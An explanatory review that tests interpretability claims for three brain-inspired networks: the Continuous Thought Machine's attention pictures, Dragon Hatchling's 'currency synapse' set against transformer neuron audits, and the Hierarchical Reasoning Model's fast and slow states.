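Sakana AI, the company that developed the CTM, made the strongest claims for the pictures. In *Introducing Continuous Thought Machines*, it called the attention patterns "a window into the model's reasoning process". In its example for photographs, attention moves from a gorilla's eyes to its nose and then to its mouth.

In the maze task, the CTM receives an image of a 39 × 39 maze and outputs a route of up to 100 moves. The researchers left position labels out of the image features, so the network can't look up features by coordinate. In the published examples, the centre of attention moves along the correct route from the start. When the researchers ran the network for twice as many ticks as in training, its attention continued along the route past the last move it could output. Training did not reward this, so it is better evidence of a general procedure than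 an ordinary example.

Still, these are examples, and Darlow and colleagues did not measure how often attention stays on the route. The pictures are also coarser than they look, because the maze's features form a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell covers about four by four squares of the maze, enough to contain both the correct corridor and a wrong one beside it. The arrows mark the centre of the average of 16 attention patterns. If half of these were on the left of the maze and half on the right, the arrow would point to the middle, even if there were no attention there.

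A picture also describes only one trained network, and another training run of the same design may look different. Darlow and colleagues trained three CTMs to track whether the number of −1s so far in a sequence of 64 values was odd or even. Two learned the task perfectly, but attention moved forward through the sequence in one and backward in the other. Maze performance also varies between runs. *Continuous Memory Machines* (Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same company, reports that three smaller CTMs trained on mazes solved 37.4% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 38.7 percentage points.

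The third kind of picture shows waves of activity. Darlow and colleagues arranged the neurons of the ImageNet model on a flat map, placing neurons with similar activity over time close together, and coloured each by its activity. Over the ticks, patches of high activity drift across the map. They compared these patterns to waves in the cortex but did not assign them a function.

### Comparisons with conventional networks

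Darlow and colleagues trained conventional baselines on most of their tasks:

| Task | Conventional networks | Matched on | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | LSTMs with 1–3 layers, feed-forward network | Width | Accuracy |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | LSTM, feed-forward network | Parameters, for the LSTM | Accuracy, reliability of stated confidence, plots of neuron activity |
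| Odd or even | LSTMs | Parameters | Accuracy |
| Arithmetic on handwritten digits | LSTMs | Parameters | Accuracy, with a remark on intermediate answers |
| Control and navigation | LSTMs | Parameters | Performance, plots of neuron activity |
| ImageNet | None | – | – |

The CTM did better on mazes than the baselines, and its advantage does not come from size, since it had 32 million parameters and they had 42 to 109 million. The best LSTM began to fail after about 20 moves. But none of these comparisons scored interpretability. The researchers described the CTM's neuron activity as richer and more diverse than the LSTM's, which could make it harder to understand.

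In the arithmetic task, the networks saw several digits and then a series of instructions to add or subtract them. Darlow and colleagues remarked that the CTM updated its answer after each instruction rather than only at the end. This bears on interpretability because a person could follow the network's progress. They noted similar behaviour in an LSTM.

Regan and colleagues could have compared the designs more directly. They trained the CTM, its successor and a range of conventional networks on 100 ImageNet classes, giving each about one million parameters on top of the same fixed vision network. The CTM and the LSTM performed almost equally well, averaging 89.4% and 89.7%. If people had rated attention maps from both without knowing which was which, the study could have tested whether the CTM's are clearer. But Regan and colleagues show maps only for the successor, which they describe as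 preserving the CTM's interpretable attention patterns.

### Changing where the network attends

Hannagan, who works at the carmaker Stellantis, ran the released ImageNet model on 1,000 photographs, one from each class. The image features can influence the rest of the network only through attention, so an experimenter can change the attention query, keep the image and weights fixed, and see whether the answer changes.

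| Change to attention | Correct answers | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Another image's query at each tick | 67.5% | 7% |
| The first query kept for all ticks | 48.0% | 34% |
| Equal weight on every grid cell | 14.5% | 80% |
| No attention | 0.1% | 100% |

Swapping the network's queries between images lowered accuracy by only 4.8 percentage points. If the gorilla picture shows a search, the drop should have been larger, because each query would depend on what the network had already found, such as a nose query following the eyes, and the queries for a gorilla would be of little use for a teapot. Each accuracy is uncertain by about 3 points, so the exact drop is unclear, but it is much smaller than the drop from keeping the first query throughout.

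The attention maps can still look well suited to each photograph because the weights depend on the image features as well as the query. For example, a query that matches sharp outlines will pick out the outline of the gorilla in one photograph and of the teapot in another. Someone who sees only the maps could easily conclude that the network chose each location for that particular object.

Hannagan also averaged the queries of many images at each tick and applied the average to 400 new images. The resulting attention maps had an average cosine similarity of 0.936 with the images' own maps, where 1 would mean the same pattern. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated maps can have a fairly high cosine, but the real maps are concentrated enough that a flat map would reach at most about 0.70. A comparison with maps from random queries would better show how impressive 0.936 is.

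These results count against an image-specific search, but they also show that attention affects the network's accuracy. Keeping the first query for all 50 ticks removed a third of the accuracy, so the network needs the sequence of queries. The 80% drop from flat attention is harder to interpret, because an equal average of all 196 cells is unlike anything the network received in training, and this unfamiliar input may have caused some of the drop. Using another image's query is a fairer test, because the network produces such queries in normal use.

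### The waves and a moving target

To explain the waves, Hannagan studied what the network would do if its memory stopped changing. With the image features, the synchronization matrix and each neuron's input history held fixed, a tick becomes an ordinary function from one set of activities to the next:

z_next = f(z)

Hannagan applied this function repeatedly. In 3,055 of 3,072 cases, the activities settled at a fixed point, z\*, where f(z\*) = z\* and further updates change nothing. For a subset of the images, Hannagan restarted the process 3,456 times, from random activities or from those of other images, and always reached the same fixed point. So at almost any moment, applying the function repeatedly would bring the network's activities to a single fixed point.

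In a normal run, the memory changes at every tick, and the target moves with it. For example, a hypothetical neuron might cover 85% of the distance to its target per tick. If it starts at 0 with a target of 10, it reaches 8.5, but by then the target is 20. It then reaches about 18.3, and the target is 30. The neuron is always near its previous target and far from its current one. The CTM behaves in much the same way, as its activity was on average 5.9 away from the previous target and 41.4 away from the current one.

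The waves reflect this moving target. Different neurons reach their highest activity at different ticks, spread almost evenly over the run. When Hannagan sorted the neurons by when their target moved, the same wave appeared as when he sorted them by their activity. As Hannagan acknowledges, this is largely expected if the activity follows the target. The original map was also bound to show part of the effect because it placed neurons that rise and fall together side by side. The explanation connects the waves to the network's equations but doesn't show why the target moves at different times for different neurons.

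The tests rule out some readings of the animation. About 77% of the target's motion, measured by squared distance, is the same for all images, so most of the wave does not depend on what is in the photograph. The wave also does not show attention moving around the image. Freezing the query left 97% of the target's motion in place, and Hannagan found no link between the wave and the attention schedule beyond what chance would produce. Activity passing down a hidden chain of neurons does not explain the wave either, because a neuron's position in the chain had almost no correlation (−0.08) with the time of its peak.

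Hannagan ran two random controls on the dynamics, a completely untrained CTM and one that kept the trained image features but had its recurrent part reset to its untrained state. Both also settled at fixed points, so the tendency to settle comes with the architecture. Training did make the updates stretch some small differences in activity about threefold before they fade, which never happened in the fully untrained network. Hannagan does not know what this stretching is for. Hannagan also did not report the same controls for the attention schedule. Images share some of that schedule by design, because every image starts from the same learned activities and so has the same first query.

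The CTM's structure helped with this analysis. Image information enters through one channel, and Hannagan could reproduce a single tick almost exactly from its parts. But the fixed-point method comes from earlier work on other recurrent networks, so its success here does not show that a CTM is easier to analyse than an LSTM. The method also describes the activity of all 4,096 neurons together and does not identify what any one of them represents.

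### Does rising certainty show reasoning?

Darlow and colleagues also plotted the CTM's certainty, which usually rises over the ticks, and described the network as becoming more certain as it reasons. Certainty depends partly on the overall size of the scores the network gives to the classes. If two classes have scores of 1 and 2, the second gets a probability of 73%. Doubling both scores raises this to 88% without any new evidence. When Hannagan rescaled the scores to the same size at every tick, the network was already highly certain at the first tick and the gradual rise disappeared.

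Certainty can even increase while accuracy falls. In another test, Hannagan froze the neurons' activities after tick 4 but let the synchronization matrix keep accumulating them. The network ended up more certain than usual, yet its accuracy at the last tick fell from 73% to 28%. The later ticks matter because the correct answer depends on a range of activities over time, but the certainty curve is a poor guide to what those ticks contribute.

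Much of the information about an image's class is present very early. For 50 of the classes, Hannagan trained probes to identify the class from different parts of the network. A probe on the average of the image features, before any ticks, was right 75% of the time. A probe on the target at the first tick reached 82%, and the best probes on the activities reached about 86% within six ticks. As with the driving controller, a conventional image network does a large part of the processing before the brain-inspired part begins.

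### Smaller models behave differently

Hannagan repeated the query tests on two CTMs with 128 neurons, one trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, which were 95% and 84% accurate. Freezing the query or swapping it between images changed these figures by no more than 0.3%, so the small models got no benefit from changing the query over time. Their attention was also less selective, spreading over about 44 of 49 cells for MNIST and 42 of 64 for CIFAR-10, but flattening it still reduced accuracy.

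The finding that the small models settle toward a moving target also held for the larger ImageNet model. But testing only the two small models would have led a researcher to conclude, wrongly for the ImageNet model, that pictures of moving attention are irrelevant to the CTM's answers. The small and large models differed in number of neurons, task difficulty and how they select pairs for the synchronization matrix, and any of these could explain why only one finding carried over. Hannagan's conclusions about attention also rest on a single trained ImageNet model.

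### How to turn a picture into a test

Hannagan's query swap is an example of a procedure that works for many visualizations. For the maze pictures, it could go as follows:

1. State what the picture predicts. If attention on the route produces the moves, then queries from a maze with a different route should make the moves go wrong.
2. Swap or remove the quantity in the picture, and change nothing else. A swap from another maze keeps the query within the range that the network normally produces. As a control, make an equally large change that leaves attention on the route.
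3. Measure the behaviour that the picture is meant to explain. For a maze, this means recording where the first wrong move occurs as well as whether the whole route is correct.
4. Repeat the test on randomly drawn mazes and on several separately trained networks, and report all the results.

Such a test is practical, and *One Model, Two Roles* (2026) describes one on a different recurrent maze solver, using five separately trained copies and the same 1,000 mazes for every condition. The network has two roles, one with mostly local attention and one with broader attention. When the researchers restricted the first role's attention to each square's neighbourhood, the network completely solved only 1.6% of the mazes, although local attention still helped it get individual squares right. Measuring only accuracy on individual squares would have missed most of the damage.

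Plausible pictures can also fail completely when tested. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) examines a model of gene activity in which some attention patterns seemed to match known links between genes. Flattening the five most promising patterns left the model's score at 0.704, and flattening the top ten left it at 0.703, both essentially its normal level. Disabling a different component in a randomly chosen layer lowered the score by 0.005, a small but statistically clear drop, which shows that damage to the model could affect the score.

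The maze CTM may well do better, because two mazes need different routes and a fixed sequence of queries should therefore be less useful than it is for photographs. Researchers would have to run the same test on an LSTM that can solve the mazes to find out whether the CTM's pictures are also more informative than a conventional network's. The LSTMs that Darlow and colleagues trained could not find long routes, so the comparison would have to start with short ones.

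## Does a "currency synapse" show that Dragon Hatchling is easier to read than a transformer?

Dragon Hatchling (BDH) is a language model, so it can be compared directly with transformers. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) compares their performance and reports that BDH rivals GPT-2-type transformers with the same number of parameters, from 10 million to 1 billion. Its best-known evidence for interpretability is the "currency synapse", a single connection that strengthens when the text mentions a currency. The synapse does track currencies or something close to them. But the researchers did not search their transformers for similar units, and several studies from late 2026 make it likely that they would have found some.

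### A memory made of synapses

BDH's neurons output only zero or positive values. For a typical token (a word or piece of a word), only about 5% of the values in one of BDH's two sets of activities are above zero. Training did not include a penalty to force this sparsity.

BDH's memory of the text it has read so far is a grid, σ, with one entry for every pair of neurons. The designers call these entries synapses. In the simplified account that opens their paper, two rules govern them:

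σ(i, j) grows by Y(i) · X(j)

A(j) grows by X(i) · σ(i, j)

Under the first rule, the synapse from neuron i to neuron j strengthens when activity in neuron j, X(j), follows activity in neuron i, Y(i). Under the second, later activity in neuron i, X(i), adds to the signal that reaches neuron j, A(j), in proportion to the synapse's strength. If Y(i) is 0.5 and X(j) is 0.4, the synapse grows by 0.2. If X(i) later reaches 1, that growth adds 0.2 to the signal reaching neuron j. Strengthening synapses this way is a form of Hebbian learning, a theory of the brain often summarized as "neurons that fire together wire together". While BDH reads, its trained weights stay fixed and its synapses change, so the synapses are its short-term memory.

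A synapse can be more selective than either of its neurons, because it strengthens only when both are active. If one neuron responds to currencies and football scores, and the other to currencies and rivers, the synapse between them will respond mostly to currencies. This makes the memory easier to read, but a selective synapse is not evidence that its neurons are selective. Multiplying the activities of two transformer neurons might also give an equally selective signal.

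BDH-GPU, the version that the company Pathway trains, does not store the full grid. In one model with 24 million parameters, each head (a quarter of the neurons) has 8,192 neurons and about 67 million possible synapses. The memory for those neurons holds 8,192 × 256 values, or about 2.1 million, which is one for every 32 synapses. To study synapses, Kosowski and colleagues rebuilt the grid from the neurons' past activities. Researchers can therefore calculate the currency synapse, but the running model stores only a compressed mixture of it and many others. The designers prove that a version of BDH with memory on its connections could behave the same way, except where it rescales its activities, but they found the currency synapse in the compressed version.

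### Finding and testing the synapse

Kosowski and colleagues examined one head in the fifth layer of an eight-layer network they had trained to translate European Parliament transcripts. They discarded very small values and negative ones, which come from how the model encodes word positions. Then they searched for synapses whose values separated sentences that contain a concept from sentences that do not. They named one of the synapses they found after currencies and another after countries.

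The published examples show both synapses on five passages, four of which are translations of a single sentence about the dollar rising against the pound. The synapses' values jump after relevant words. The same synapse responds to "British Pound" and to the French "livre sterling", which is good evidence that it tracks meaning rather than spelling. However, a network trained to translate has to link the two phrases somewhere.

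To test the currency synapse more formally, the researchers had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that mention no currency. Politics is a sensible contrast because sentences about it often name countries, which helps rule out the possibility that the synapse merely responds to country names.

The researchers compared the two sets with the Mann–Whitney U test. It pairs every currency sentence with every politics sentence, which makes 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, and U is the number of pairs in which the currency sentence has the higher synapse value (a tie counts as half). They obtained U = 2,368. The chance that a random currency sentence outscores a random politics sentence is therefore

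2,368 / 2,500 = 0.947

The rank-biserial correlation puts the same result on a scale where 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation:

r = 2 × 0.947 − 1 = 0.894

The paper prints 0.86 instead. The usual formula does not give that number, but the difference is too small to change any conclusion.

In the remaining 132 pairs, the politics sentence scored higher. This could be because three currency sentences each scored below 44 of the politics sentences, or because many sentences overlapped slightly. The first would suggest that the synapse misses a few currencies entirely, and the second that its signal is generally noisy. A plot of the 100 values would distinguish the two.

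### What a tiny p-value rules out

If the synapse had nothing to do with currencies, U would average 1,250, with a standard deviation of about 145. The observed value is 7.7 standard deviations above that average. The probability of such a result by chance is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, which agrees with the paper's p < 10⁻¹⁴.

Luck is not a plausible explanation for this result, even though a search through millions of synapses will turn up some that separate two sets of sentences by chance. The standard correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of candidates. With 67 million candidates, the corrected value would still be about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Even this correction is probably too strict, because the researchers describe the 100 sentences as confirmation of a synapse they had already found.

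However, the 0.947 is more informative than the p-value, which depends on the amount of data as well as the strength of the effect. A synapse that scored a currency sentence above a politics sentence only 60% of the time would be too weak to call a currency detector, but with 1,000 sentences of each kind it would also reach a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴.

Pathway's *What emerges in trained BDH models* (August 2026) nonetheless describes the same test as "proof of interpretability even at small scales". It says that the synapse reacts to all mentions of currencies and that individual synapses encode concepts. It adds no new synapse test, so the evidence is still one statistical result for one synapse.

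### Currencies and nothing else?

A monosemantic unit must respond to its own concept and not to unrelated ones. The test checked the currency synapse against only one other topic, politics. A synapse that responds to financial news in general would have passed, because sentences about exchange rates are financial news and most sentences about politics are not. A synapse that responds to both currencies and fishing quotas would also have passed, if few of the politics sentences mentioned fishing. A harder test would include sentences about share prices, budgets, gold and "pound" as a unit of weight.

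Testing equal numbers of sentences with and without currencies also makes the synapse look more reliable than it would be in ordinary text. Suppose currencies come up in 1% of sentences, and the synapse passes some threshold for 90% of those sentences and 5% of the others. These rates are invented but compatible with the published U. In 10,000 sentences, the synapse would correctly flag 90 of the 100 about currencies and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 flagged sentences, about 15%, would be about currencies. With equal numbers of both kinds, the same rates would raise that share to about 95%.

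For 90% of the synapse's activations in ordinary text to be correct, it could respond to only about one in a thousand unrelated sentences. Fifty politics sentences are too few to establish a rate that low. That would require testing the synapse on many thousands of sentences from the transcripts and reading a random sample of those that activate it.

The results also don't show how common such synapses are. The researchers looked for readable examples and presented two. If a million of the 67 million synapses in a head were perfectly readable, there would be plenty of examples to find, but the other 98.5% would remain unexplained. A random sample of active synapses would give a much better idea of how readable BDH's memory is.

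The test also does not show whether the model uses the synapse. A fairly direct way to check would be to subtract the synapse's contribution from the compressed memory and see whether translations of currency names get worse. If they did not, the synapse could still be a useful indicator for an observer, but it would not explain how BDH translates "livre sterling".

### Other signs of order inside BDH

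Kosowski and colleagues have broader evidence that BDH is organised, some of which includes the random controls that the synapse test lacks. They trained the 24-million-parameter model five times from different random starting points and reconstructed the fixed connections between its neurons. In the head they chose as representative, the strongest 46,820 of the 67 million possible connections form clusters. Random graphs and random matrices built in the same compressed way have almost no such clusters at comparable densities. However, the researchers did not establish what each cluster does, and Han and colleagues found that ordinary language models also develop specialised groups of neurons.

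BDH's activity also falls when its input becomes predictable. In one experiment, the network read a random eight-letter word eight times in a row. In its second layer, between 4.0% and 7.5% of the neurons were active while it memorised the word, and about 2.5% during the repetitions. An observer could use this to tell when the input is new, but not what the input is.

A third experiment tested whether knowledge learned in separate models stays separate when the models are combined. The researchers trained a model to translate between English and Spanish, made two copies, and trained one further on French and the other on Portuguese. They then joined the copies by placing their neurons side by side, without further training. The combined model translated into English almost as well as the separate models, with a prediction error of 0.40 from French, compared with 0.36 for the French model.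 It was much worse from English into French, with an error of 0.77 compared with 0.31, and it mixed languages within a sentence. The designers attribute the success to well-separated concepts, but the mixing suggests that the separation is only partial.

### The search nobody reported on a transformer

The researchers had already trained GPT-2-type transformers on translation to compare performance, so they could have given those models the same sentences and looked for the unit that best separates the sentences. They also acknowledge, in the paper's summary of the two architectures, that GPT-2-type transformers show "evidence of monosemantic neurons for important concepts".

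A fair comparison would need a similar number of candidates from each model. The best of 67 million synapses will usually be cleaner than the best of a few thousand neurons, even if a typical synapse is no cleaner than a typical neuron. Researchers could compare BDH's neurons with a transformer's neurons. They could also multiply the activities of transformer neurons in pairs and add up the products over a sentence, as BDH's synapses do. The 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs, which is more than enough candidates.

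Even if BDH did better in such a comparison, its brain-inspired memory might not be the reason. Kosowski and colleagues say that the synapses' selectivity results directly from sparse neuron activity, which they attribute partly to the ReLU function. Conventional networks can use ReLU too, so a transformer with ReLU neurons and equally sparse activity would be a better baseline than a standard one.

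The performance comparison and the synapse result may come from different versions of BDH. According to Pathway's 2026 account, an extended variant developed for internal use, BDH-GPU′, matches the transformer on translation, whereas the synapse result comes from the 2025 paper. If the extended variant has different synapses, users might have to choose between the version with the best performance and the version with the published synapse result.

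### Ordinary neurons in late 2026

Newer tools have made the contrast with transformers less obvious than it seemed in 2023, when most researchers believed that transformer neurons mixed unrelated concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available transformer with 32 billion parameters. Neurons in such models can output positive or negative values, and Cammarata counted each direction, or pole, separately. About 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

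Counting poles gives better numbers than counting neurons would. If each pole independently had a 90% chance of having a single main job, only 81% of neurons would have two such poles, and the two might do different jobs. Poles are still a reasonable choice for a comparison with BDH, because BDH's neurons have only a positive side.

Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things have spread from one thing to related ones during training. One neuron began as a detector of the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another example, quoted by thezvi, is a neuron that fired on "pr" and also on some scrambled-looking web addresses and Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, they turned out to be "pr" words too. If connecting English with French counts in favor of the currency synapse,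 this neuron's connections should count similarly.

A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict judge could count as three topics. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activity and calls the whole argument a working hypothesis. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and he thinks several of its examples still look mixed.

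Cammarata's work on images offers BDH's designers some support, because it shows that architecture can make a large difference to interpretability. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network. After architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of the layer's neurons easy to interpret. But these were ordinary changes that help deep layers learn, and none required a model of the brain.

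*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of neurons more directly, though it is not an independent check because Cammarata is a co-author. AI agents investigated neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts transformer, and wrote a short description of each. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text makes for an easy comparison, as the politics sentences did for BDH, so the same warning about false alarms in ordinary text applies.

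Tigges and colleagues' second test is harder to pass with a vague description. They switched a neuron off, which made the network predict text less well, and then replaced its strong activity with values that a model had guessed for each token from the description. The guesses undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have undone. Describing a neuron specific to exchange rates only as "finance" would probably do worse, because the model would guess activity on the wrong tokens. The researchers also acknowledge that some neurons respond to a mix of concepts.

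*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, offers a different kind of evidence. It examines what a neuron contributes to the network's output as well as what makes it fire. Each neuron in a transformer's ordinary layers adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activity, to a running total that later layers use. Shone and Dunlap translated these lists into words and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

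One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why the output matters. It fires on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on text about who wrote the Gospel of John. In both cases it adds "John", but someone who looked only at the inputs would call the neuron mixed. The 1% figure covers only what a neuron contributes in a single context, so a neuron that does unrelated jobs in different contexts could still pass. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 99% of neurons are monosemantic.

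### How much of the contrast is left?

Sparse activity no longer separates BDH from transformers as sharply as its designers suggest. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity for each token in a transformer's expert layers, prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The remaining 7.8% is close to BDH's 5%. BDH still has an advantage because its inactive neurons are at exactly zero, so an analyst can ignore them completely. The transformer's weak activity contributes a little, and explaining it may take a disproportionate amount of work.

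Pathway suggests that users may be able to monitor BDH's synapses in real time, diagnose unexpected behaviour and intervene. Shone and Dunlap (2026) used ordinary transformer neurons for similar purposes in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, and there are no comparable results for the currency synapse. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Some neurons could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

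None of this means transformers are easy to understand. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's broader worry that knowing some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture, because a harmless-looking neuron could contribute to something dangerous in combination with others. The same worry applies to BDH, because a list of readable synapses would not explain what the synapses do together.

BDH could still be easier to read than a transformer at small sizes. Its designers claim monosemantic synapses in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, while the best recent results for ordinary neurons come from models with billions. Small transformers may be harder to read. Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model in 2023, the median score was 0 out of 14. Those ratings predate the current tools, so they can't be used to judge how a small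 transformer would compare with BDH today.

The most distinctive part of the designers' claim is about memory, which the 2026 studies of neurons hardly address. A transformer stores separate lists of numbers for each earlier token and uses them through attention, while BDH adds everything into one fixed-size memory. If BDH's synapses were readable, an analyst could check what that memory currently holds without going back through the text. Researchers could test this advantage by searching a transformer's stored lists for a value that tracks currencies, first with the same 100 sentences and then with a much larger sample of ordinary text.

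## Do the fast and slow parts of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model do the jobs they were designed for?

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a slow high-level part, meant for abstract planning, and a fast low-level part, meant for detailed computation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced it as a brain-inspired network with 27 million parameters that solves hard Sudokus and mazes. Later tests do not support this division. On Sudoku, the slow part holds the current answer, cell by cell, and the fast part holds temporary working. On mazes, the fast part influences the route much more than the slow part does. The split is still useful to researchers because they can change one part without changing the other.

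### Two networks at two speeds

HRM takes in a whole puzzle as a grid of symbols and outputs a completed grid. It keeps a low-level state, z_L, and a high-level state, z_H, each with 512 numbers for every cell. A separate four-layer transformer updates each state:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) after every T steps

Here x is the puzzle and T is 2 in the published models. A segment consists of two such cycles, so it contains four fast updates and two slow ones. At the end of a segment, the network computes an answer from z_H. It can then run another segment from its current states, up to a total of 16 segments.

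The two transformers have the same architecture and differ only in their connections and update rates. Only z_L receives the puzzle directly, only z_H feeds the output, and z_H changes half as often as z_L. The equations don't require z_H to plan.

The designers also expected the fast state to settle into a temporary equilibrium before each slow update gave it a new starting point. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) pointed out that the designers demonstrated this with seven fast steps per slow update but used two in their experiments. She proposed a simpler reading, without biology or hierarchy, in which the slow state (z_H) is the current answer and the fast state (z_L) is working memory.

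### A likeness to the cortex

In the mouse cortex, activity varies along more dimensions in areas that are higher in the processing hierarchy. Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in HRM using the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the variance of the activity along one of its principal directions. Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4² / 4 = 4. If the variances are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 13² / 103, or about 1.6, because one direction dominates.

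Over 100 Sudokus, the ratio was 89.95 for the high-level state and 30.22 for the low-level state. The first is about three times the second, compared with about 2.25 times in the mouse cortex. In an untrained copy of HRM, the ratios were 40.75 and 42.09, so the difference depends on training.

This random control strengthens the study, but the result does not show that z_H plans. Solved Sudokus differ in many ways, so any state that stores the answer should vary along many dimensions. When the designers increased the number of puzzles from 10 to 100, the ratio grew for z_H and stayed about the same for z_L, as one would also expect if z_H only stored the answers. They did not measure a conventional recurrent network the same way, and they acknowledge that the evidence is correlational.

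### Pictures of a search

The designers also decoded HRM's states into grids at each step to see how its answer developed. In mazes, the network seemed to explore several routes at once and then eliminate the bad ones. In Sudoku, its behaviour resembled a depth-first search, in which a solver follows one guess until it fails and then backtracks. The designers presented these descriptions as preliminary.

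Across 300 mazes, however, most of HRM's 16 segments added little. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, decoded the model's answers and found a valid path from start to goal in 24.7% of them after the first segment and 88.7% after the second. The figure then levelled off near 93%.

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) sets aside the fast/slow split and follows the network from segment to segment on Sudoku. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly. On a single hard puzzle, it often drops quickly to a plateau and stays there for many segments, then either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches it. The average looks smooth because the sudden drops happen at different times on different puzzles.

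During a plateau, the state often hovers near a false fixed point, a wrong answer that further updates hardly change. In one example, small changes to this wrong answer would have broken more Sudoku rules. Ren and Liu concluded that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning. As evidence, they gave HRM nine versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 55.0% to 73.2%, although the versions are logically identical. HRM also failed on some Sudokus with only one blank cell, until Ren and Liu added easier puzzles to its training.

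"Guessing" is an interpretation, because the error depends only on the decoded answer. During a plateau, the states could be making progress that the answer does not yet reflect. But the plateaus are evidence against an orderly search.

### Does the hierarchy improve performance?

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports the first outside test of the architecture. ARC Prize, which is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, runs ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Its researchers replaced HRM's two parts with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training procedure. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, which also used more computation. Repeated refinement made a much larger difference, as allowing a second segment raised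 the score by 13 points and going from one segment to eight doubled it.

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the high-level module and doubled the low-level one to eight layers. This network performed about as well as the original or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

Rodrigues and Kang compared HRM with four conventional baselines of 25 to 28 million parameters on 500 Sudokus. A recurrent transformer, which refines a single state 16 times, solved 51.4%, slightly more than HRM. A universal transformer, which also reuses its weights from step to step, solved 48.4%. A plain transformer that makes one pass solved at most 0.4%, and a GRU that reads the grid once solved none. They used the same 500 puzzles to choose the best of several saved versions of the recurrent transformer, and the other versions solved only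 25% to 34%, so it is safer to call its result a tie with HRM than a win. This selection cannot explain the much larger gap between the networks that refine their answers and those that do not.

The idea of two speeds may still be useful. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model keeps both states but updates them with one small network. It solved 87.4% of the Sudokus in the full test set, compared with 82.4% when each state had its own network. With only one state, accuracy fell to 71.9%. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) set out to explain this drop in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*. They built a network with a single state in which some numbers change quickly and others slowly, and computed the output from only the slower half. It scored 3.8 points higher than the Tiny Recursive Model on Sudoku and matched it on mazes.

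Glass and colleagues argue that a slow route to the output makes it harder for a network to memorise its training puzzles, an explanation that does not involve planning. In their runs, a plain single-state network got over 99% of its training puzzles right but at most 57.4% of new ones.

All these comparisons measure only performance. A part that isn't needed for a high score could still have a clear job in the networks that include it, so finding out what HRM's parts do requires tests inside the network.

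### Removing and swapping the states

Rodrigues and Kang ran such tests on the released HRM models for Sudoku and mazes. They set a state to zero, froze it, or replaced it with the state from another puzzle. Without intervention, HRM got about 80% of Sudoku cells right and found a valid path in about 93% of mazes. The table shows the changes from these baselines in percentage points.

| Intervention | State | Sudoku, correct cells | Maze, valid paths |
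|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in every segment | High-level | −19.3 | −32.5 |
| | Low-level | −19.3 | −8.5 |
| Zero in the last segment only | High-level | −26.0 | −38.5 |
| Zero in any one segment | Low-level | −1.0 at most | −4.5 at most |
| Swap in the fifth segment | High-level | −60.6 | −0.8 |
| | Low-level | −2.3 | −43.2 |

On Sudoku, zeroing either state in every segment lowered the score by the same amount, but in the other tests, disrupting the high-level state did more damage. Zeroing the low-level state once had almost no effect, presumably because the network can rebuild it from the high-level state and the puzzle. Zeroing the high-level state lowered the score by 6.8 points when done in the first segment and by 26.0 when done in the last, as one would expect if that state gradually accumulates the answer. Freezing the high-level state near the start lowered the score by 9.1 points,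 while freezing the low-level state made almost no difference.

The swaps provide the clearest evidence. When Rodrigues and Kang inserted another puzzle's high-level state in the last segment, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 11.6%. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree in about one cell out of nine, or 11.1%, so this is roughly the accuracy to expect if the network output the other puzzle's solution. In the example they show, the network even overwrote digits given in the puzzle it was solving. This fits Jolicoeur-Martineau's reading of the high-level state as the current answer.

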